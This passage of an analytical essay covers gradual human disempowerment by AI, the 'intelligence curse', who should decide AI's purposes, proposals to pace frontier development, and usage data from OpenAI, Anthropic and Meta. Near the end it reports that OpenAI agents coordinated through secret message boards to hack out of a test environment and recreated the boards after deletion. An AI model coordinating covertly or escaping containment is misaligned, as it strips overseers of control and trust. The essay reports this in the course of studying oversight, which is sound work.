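In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending. Companies grow coffee because people with wages want to drink it. If most wages disappeared, companies would sell to whoever still had money, and those buyers might mainly be other automated companies.

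Culture depends on people too, because an idea that ruins its followers usually dies out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. An ideology that AI systems could write, improve and spread among themselves wouldn't depend on people in this way.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of autonomous drones would carry out such an order unless someone had designed it not to.

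These changes could reinforce each other. An AI company could spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, win laws that let it automate more, and then have more profits to spend. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government replaces lost wages with public payments, people come to rely on it for income just as it stops needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich while this happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the states they live in, even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever. In their worse scenario, AI outbids people for necessities, which Smith also feared.

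The second step needs some correction, because being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Cotton planters in the American South needed the people they enslaved, but treated them appallingly. People have protection when they can withhold something the powerful need. AI would still weaken that protection, and Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* raises this worry about workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption, when a war, a financial crisis or a public backlash might stop it. It adds that gradual change gives people many chances to notice. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that any company or country that holds back will lose ground to those that don't, so people need to coordinate as well as notice. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions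 AI makes, and how complex laws are becoming. They admit that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on governments' and companies' incentives to invest in people. Suppose a year of school costs a government $15,000 and raises a child's lifetime earnings by $60,000 in today's money. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $18,000, so the spending pays for itself. If AI made the child's skills worth 90% less, the government would get back only $1,800. It might still pay for the schooling out of kindness or to win votes, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

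Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals often do worse than others. A ruler who gets his money from oil wells doesn't need educated taxpayers. In an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expected people to be locked into the outcome within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most economic activity. That timeline seems too precise, because oil states have turned out very differently.

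Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with resource income of about $8,000 per person. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog point out that Oman greatly expanded public services and had one of the world's fastest falls in child mortality, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed very poor. They think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. A ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less to fear from a revolt and so, by their reasoning, less reason to share.

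The comparison with oil has other limits. EBSCO's *Resource curse* describes how a large export industry can draw workers away from other businesses and push up prices at home, which slows growth even under a well-meaning government. An oil state's failure is therefore not always evidence about its rulers' incentives. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong also objected that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to get rid of us, making taxes a minor concern.

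Norway is the most encouraging case. It found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with little corruption, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway shows that a good government can receive a huge income without neglecting its people. But about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, and Norwegians run its hospitals and serve in its army, so the case doesn't show how a government would treat people it didn't need at all.

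A democracy that got 80% of its revenue from five AI companies would be in a weaker position than Norway, which taxes oil profits at 78% and can do so partly because oil fields can't be moved. An AI company could threaten to do its computing in a country with lower taxes. Data centres take years to build, so the threat might work slowly, but ministers would still have reason to listen to the companies' chief executives before voters. An international minimum tax would help. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum in 2021, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from much of it, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

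However, democracies already spend a lot on people who bring in little revenue. Most rich countries support pensioners generously, partly because so many of them vote. That is good evidence against the strongest version of the intelligence curse. But pensioners also have children who work, and workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. If hardly anyone worked, people without jobs wouldn't have these allies.

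### Votes, shares and AI advocates

People don't have to be productive to vote, so voting is the most obvious protection. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less as politicians came to rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave currently needs police, soldiers and officials to go along with him. If AI did their jobs, the outcome could depend on whether it obeyed the president or the courts. For this reason, Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation. Such controls may matter more than any reform of voting, because an election can't remove a president if nobody enforces the result.

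People could also own part of the AI economy through the accounts and public funds that economists have proposed for sharing the gains. Suppose AI investments return 20% a year, and a woman lives on half of her return and reinvests the rest. After 20 years she is almost seven times richer, but her stake has shrunk by more than four fifths relative to that of an owner who started with the same amount and reinvested everything. She would be very comfortable but have much less influence over what companies do. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's historical parallel of England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares also protect people only while a government upholds their property rights.

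Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, which would argue for people's interests and keep up with the AIs on the other side. A delegate could read a 3,000-page bill overnight, warn a pensioner that a clause on page 2,140 would cut her heating allowance, and help her organise with a million others before the vote. That would be an improvement on today, when most people never find out what is in a bill. But a delegate mostly helps people use the bargaining power they already have. If the government doesn't need the pensioner's vote, taxes or cooperation, even a good argument may not change its decision.

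### Who gets left out

If people keep enough power to choose what AI is for, they still have to decide who makes that choice. Every way of making it gives some people much more say than others.

| Who decides | How people can influence the decision | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Buying, or refusing to buy | People with little money, and bystanders |
| Firms | Owning shares, or having skills the firm needs | Most of the public |
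| Legislatures | Voting and campaigning | Foreigners and children |
| International agreement | Pressing their own government | Citizens of dictatorships, and weak countries |

Markets are good at finding out what customers want, but they give more weight to customers with more money. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, yet drug companies long neglected it because the patients were poor. AI companies can act faster than governments and understand their own models best. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should set standards together voluntarily, because passing laws takes time. But unelected companies would then be making rules for everyone.

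Legislatures have a better claim to speak for the public, at least in democracies. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared their slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, but he thinks policy can't directly settle how people should find purpose, which he calls "something to be collectively worked out by society as a whole". A vote in the US Congress would leave out about 96% of the world's people. A treaty could include them, but the Chinese government would sign for 1.4 billion people who have never been able to vote it out. None of these methods gives a vote to future generations, who may have the most at stake.

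Most uses of AI don't need a common purpose. A hospital can use it to find tumours while a studio uses it to make games, and neither needs the other's approval. But if a company builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, everyone has to live with the result, including people who were never its customers. So it makes sense to leave ordinary uses to markets, and to expect much wider agreement before anyone takes a risk that others can't avoid.

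### Putting off the choice

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people don't have to choose a final goal yet, just as a teenager can get a good education before she knows what career she wants. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a January 2026 essay, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

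According to *Why viatopia is important*, MacAskill has suggested that in viatopia the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He and Toby Ord earlier promoted a "long reflection", in which a safe and stable society would debate what a good life is. He now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

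The proposal is appealing because people who disagree about almost everything else could support it. Someone who wants a life of leisure and someone who wants to settle other planets both have reason to avoid extinction. But putting off a choice favours some outcomes. A couple who put off deciding whether to have children may wait too long. An 80-year-old who hopes AI will cure her cancer loses more from a slow, careful debate than her granddaughter does. Keeping every future open might also require an authority strong enough to stop anyone from closing one off, and that authority may not want to give up its power when the debate ends.

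MacAskill could reply that viatopia doesn't have to be completely neutral, only fairer than letting whoever builds superintelligence first decide for everyone. It probably would be. But he still needs to persuade people who think they already know what future to aim for. A successionist who believes AI should inherit the world sees delay as waste, while a Catholic may think some futures are wrong and that nobody should keep them open.

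### Who must consent, and how much time that takes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. According to the institute, the signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

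The signatories are right that technical safety doesn't amount to consent. A surgeon who is sure an operation will succeed still has to ask the patient. But the statement leaves open which public has to agree and how to measure that agreement. A majority of Americans couldn't consent for Nigerians, and requiring every country to agree would let a single government block superintelligence forever.

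In July 2026, AI company employees made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. This would give industry, government and society "the option to buy time". One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they had different views on slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. According to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and Altman said that society might need time to "harden around these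 new capability levels".

These employees have influence because their companies need them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned as chief executive, and he was back within days. If AI takes over AI research, as OpenAI plans, researchers will lose this influence, an early example of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. That prospect gives them a reason to secure outside controls while their companies still need them.

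In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown now. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI safer. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also says society must have a say and that more time for public debate would be good.

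A year or two may be enough to fix many technical problems, but it is a short time for legislation. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law began to take effect, in stages, only in August 2024. Amodei's plan is therefore more likely to give engineers enough time than voters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of this but objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence and encourages others to race too. The objection is fair, though a company at the front can also offer evidence about the risks that outsiders don't have.

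### The case against delay

Zuckerberg's point about conflicting values is also an objection to delay, because no amount of extra time would remove the conflicts. In his essay for Meta, he also warns that restricting what individuals can use leads towards centralisation, especially if other countries are less strict. He proposes that labs give the government early versions of new models during training, so that government engineers can find and fix security flaws without delaying anyone's access.

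This is a good argument against a delay meant to perfect one benevolent ruler, but Amodei wants the time for a different purpose. An AI that breaks into other companies' computers is dangerous whatever its users value. Early access for the government would help with known kinds of flaw, but testers might need more time than Zuckerberg allows if nobody understood why a model behaved as it did.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's president, Xi Jinping, reportedly dismissed the same proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's claim is plausible if the winner can control what it builds, but otherwise the winner might only be the first to lose control. His administration has still taken at least one precaution, setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

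Delay also means more deaths from causes that AI could prevent. Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, roughly the number that cancer now causes, and a slowdown postponed this by one year. The slowdown would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than one in 800. Someone who puts that risk at 10% could easily think a year of safety research would reduce it by that much, but anyone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that companies would waste the year, should oppose the delay.

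### What the public says it wants

Surveys show much more support for caution than for speed, at least in the United States. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question makes the trade-off clear but doesn't mention competition with China, which might have changed some answers.

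The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. In figures quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who want a permanent ban, so we can't tell from it how many would accept superintelligence if it were safe. The institute campaigns for a ban, but Gallup's result suggests that its stance didn't create the support for caution.

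Neither survey asked what AI should be for. The Pew Research Center came closer in June 2025, when it asked 5,023 American adults what role AI should play in various activities. About two thirds wanted it to have at least a small role in developing medicines, while 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. Half were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Americans are unusually worried: across the 25 countries Pew surveyed that year, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned.

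Most of these answers come from people who have had little reason to study the subject. Ireland found a better way to consult the public about abortion. From November 2016, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people spent five weekends hearing from experts and campaigners, and then recommended changing the constitution. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed. The process took about a year and a half, within the extra time Amodei hopes for, but the Irish had already been arguing about abortion for decades.

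## What companies build and what people use AI for

People show what they want from AI by how they use it, as well as by what they say in surveys, and companies show what they want by what they build. This behavior can be used to test the purposes that companies announce. To keep the test fair, it helps to decide in advance what would count against each claim, because a determined critic can make almost anything look like hypocrisy afterwards.

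| Company | Stated purpose | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help people do more, without automating everything | Customers mostly use its products to do without people, or its own researchers stop choosing what to study |
| Anthropic | Bring cures and prosperity while people stay in control | It keeps giving Claude more work after its staff can no longer check the results |
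| Meta | Give each person an agent that follows their goals | The agents favour advertisers over users, or the best ones go mainly to whoever can pay most |

Usage data is the easiest evidence to find, but it shows only what people want from products already on sale. Revenue shows whom a company needs to please. A company's research priorities may be better evidence of its aims, since it often sets them before any customer has asked for the result.

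### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations that adults had on personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI. A language model classified one message from each conversation, so no researcher read the messages. The share of messages related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, but their number more than tripled because total use grew so quickly.

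Users asked for information or advice in 49% of all messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and expressed a thought or feeling without asking for anything in 11%. In 56% of work messages, they asked it to produce something, usually a piece of writing. But in about two thirds of all writing requests, they asked it to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. Most of this looks like help for individuals, which fits OpenAI's claim. However, a company wouldn't automate its call centre through its employees' personal accounts, so the study would have missed the most likely evidence against that claim.

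OpenAI now regularly publishes similar data. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analysed all the files and found that the work-related share of requests fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Programmers surely still use AI, but many have probably moved to Codex, which the data don't cover.

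Small differences between editions mean little. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* notes that both studies used the same classifier instructions, yet information-seeking made up 24% of messages in mid-2025 in the first and 18.3% in the second. OpenAI hasn't explained the gap.

Most use is also personal in poorer countries. A later study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), puts the personal share at 55% to 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Much of the rest is coursework. Health is a leading personal topic in all four. Many Pakistanis also ask religious questions, though most Americans told Pew that AI should stay out of religious matters.

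OpenAI's account of these habits has changed. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* concluded from the first study that people value ChatGPT most "as an advisor". Its *From asking to doing* (August 2026) announced that AI was becoming something people put to work. The main evidence was that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside work. Because that compares settings, it doesn't show a change over time. Use may well have changed, though, since OpenAI's finance chief says that Codex produces 99.8% of the tokens the company generates for its own staff. AI mostly gives advice if use is measured by messages, but agents carrying out tasks produce nearly all the text it generates inside OpenAI.

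The best support for individual empowerment in OpenAI's data is a study of more than 800,000 work messages sent by Americans. According to Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) ("ChatGPT erases boundaries between jobs in 43.5% of tasks"), most messages were about things nearly everyone does, such as writing emails. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own, or 16.8% of all messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs* gives reviewing contracts and fixing websites as examples of such tasks.

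A café owner who could never afford a lawyer gains from a free AI contract review, and no lawyer loses work. If she would otherwise have paid a lawyer, the same request automates part of the lawyer's job. The study can't distinguish between these cases, and it doesn't measure the quality of the review.

### When a conversation counts as automation

Anthropic (2026) tries to measure this more directly by sorting conversations with its Claude models into five types in the March edition of its Economic Index. Two types count as automation. In "directive" conversations, someone hands over a task, such as translating a document, and in "feedback loops" they also ask for corrections. The other three types, which count as augmentation, are working on a task together, having Claude check something, and learning.

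In the first edition of Anthropic's index, augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53% on Claude's chat service in February 2026. These figures suggest that people work with Claude more often than they hand tasks over to it, but the figures are easy to misread.

The categories "automation" and "augmentation" describe how someone uses Claude in a conversation and don't measure the effect on jobs. A nurse who tells Claude to write up her notes counts as automating, though she may spend the time she saves with patients. A manager who spends an hour learning from Claude how to run his department with five fewer people counts as augmenting. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the distinction "subtle".

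People can also move from one product to another. Suppose they have 100 conversations with Claude, 53 of them collaborative, and then move a representative 30 of these tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent, where they hand over the whole job. Augmentation still makes up 53% of the remaining chats, but only about 37 of the 100 tasks are now collaborative.

This has partly happened. In the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. When people write a blog post in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt.

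Anthropic found in September 2025 that when businesses connected their own software to Claude, 77% of uses involved automation, compared with about half of chats. The automated share of this business traffic had fallen sharply by February 2026. That fall may be weak evidence of how much people delegate, because by then much of the traffic came from Claude Code, which breaks a job into many small requests that the index counts separately.

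Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for the June edition. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may have been keener on AI to begin with, although the result held when Anthropic allowed for how long they had used Claude. Over half hoped to do meaningful work alongside AI in the next ten years, and just over half hoped AI would do the tedious parts. Only 12% of the respondents were women and about 30% worked in computing, so they don't represent the general population.

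### What the laboratories automate first

AI companies have been quickest to automate their own work. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. "Leading" means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. The figure comes from Anthropic, whose own models did the rating, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

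OpenAI says that by September it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Both the intern's abilities and this ratio are self-reported. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Much of that work was coding, troubleshooting and monitoring, and people still decided what needed doing.

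So far, OpenAI passes the part of the test about its own researchers, but the system planned for 2028 might not. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, while Fortune describes it as able to set its own research questions. Setting its own questions would be hard to reconcile with Altman and Pachocki's hope that people will still decide what is worth doing.

These companies understand AI research better than any other work, and a computer can often check whether code runs, so automating research first doesn't show that they want to replace everyone. But a company that mainly wanted to complement human skill would probably have started with nurses or electricians. Automating AI research makes most sense for someone who wants more capable AI as soon as possible and expects the benefits to follow.

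For Anthropic, part of the test is whether staff can still check what their AI agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour of human work. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. If that output grew tenfold, reading one week's worth would take five weeks. Staff would have to check samples or rely on other AI systems to check the work.

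People still slow the agents down, though. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their sessions waiting for a person. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents work for only a little over one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. This limits how much AI can save overall, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to review less.

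### Meta's advertising and its personal agents

Meta promises agents that serve each user, but it gets "substantially all" of its revenue from advertising, according to the annual report quoted in Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critique of Zuckerberg's essay. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and its operating margin has fallen from 43% to 31%.

About 3.5 billion people use Meta's apps every day, so the company is spending around $40 per daily user in one year. If the agents are free, Meta will have to recover this money through more valuable advertising, sales of extra computing power, or some new business.

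Suppose a woman asks her agent for running shoes. The best pair for her earns Meta nothing, while a slightly worse pair earns it $15. If the agent recommends the worse pair, it is serving Meta's goals instead of hers. Advertising revenue alone doesn't show that an agent will do this. Advertising also pays for web search, which helps billions of people, and companies that charge their customers directly can exploit them too. Researchers could test for it by sending an agent thousands of shopping requests and comparing its recommendations with what advertisers pay.

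Platformer says that Zuckerberg's policy proposals, such as faster approval of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data, closely match Meta's commercial interests. Meta has also created four political action committees to fight state AI laws, and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, it agreed to build a data centre that will eventually cover about six square miles. The deal involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements, and state officials announced it without first holding a public meeting. Giving residents a chance to discuss the project would arguably have been more consistent with Meta's stated aim of letting people decide what matters in their own lives.

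### Whether grand purposes are a sales pitch

Daly calls Zuckerberg's essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". He thinks the promise of superintelligence is useful to Meta even if the technology never arrives. If a machine that cures all disease is a few years away, one more gas plant or tax break seems minor by comparison. Investors hear about a market big enough to justify any amount of spending.

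The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a broader case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers can test a system that has a defined task, but nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because nobody can specify everything it is supposed to do.
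2. Companies pursue it anyway, largely because their founders and funders took from these movements a vision of AI bringing utopia.
3. The movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and keep some of its prejudices.
4. Talk of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid answering for the harm they do now, such as building biased systems and underpaying the people who label their data.

The first step is an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the motives of people at these companies. It supports building systems for defined tasks, which Aguirre also wants. The third step is much weaker. Ronald Fisher, who developed many of the statistical methods behind clinical trials, was a eugenicist, but that is no reason to distrust a vaccine trial. The movements also contain people who strongly disagree, including longtermists who want to stop AGI altogether.

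A bad motive doesn't make an argument unsound, and Daly's best criticisms concern the content of Zuckerberg's essay. He says it uses "superintelligence" more than fifty times without defining it, and that it presents central control and Meta's plan as the only options, leaving out independent audits and legal liability.

A source's motive is a reason to doubt claims we have to take on trust, but not an objection to independent evidence the source passes on. The figures on automated research are closer to claims taken on trust, and the companies that publish them also raise money on the strength of their progress.

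### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both the promised utopia and the predicted catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations eventually change how they work. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without making the last much faster.

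Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for how AI will spread is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

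They also expect people to keep control, with more and more human work consisting of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They compare this to heavy lifting, where machines took over the work and people became crane operators, directing machines much stronger than themselves. Supervisors needn't be as capable as the AI, because they can use audits, monitoring and limits on what it may access.

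Some evidence from 2026 fits this well. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a company that tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards.

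ChatGPT's growth to more than a billion users is weaker evidence against the view that AI spreads slowly than it looks, because most messages from personal accounts have nothing to do with work. A better counterexample is Anthropic, where the share of research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI spreads most easily in an AI company, which has no patients to protect and whose staff built the tool. That is a good reply, but it is consistent with AI itself improving very quickly while hospitals and schools change slowly, and their forecast that humans will stay in control has to hold in that case too.

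The evidence on human oversight of AI is mixed. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. But supervising an AI doesn't guarantee control over it. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment. When OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents made new ones.

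Companies also have a reason to supervise AI less. OpenAI's finance chief counts oversight among the costs of getting a successful result, along with retries and errors. Narayanan and Kapoor think that accidents and regulation will push companies to supervise it more. OpenAI's pause in September is an example, though it came after the damage.

Oversight also takes skill. Today's supervisors learned to judge code by writing it, but the share of junior technical hires at Anthropic has fallen from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today. If other companies do the same, in twenty years there may be more supervising jobs than people who know how to do them.
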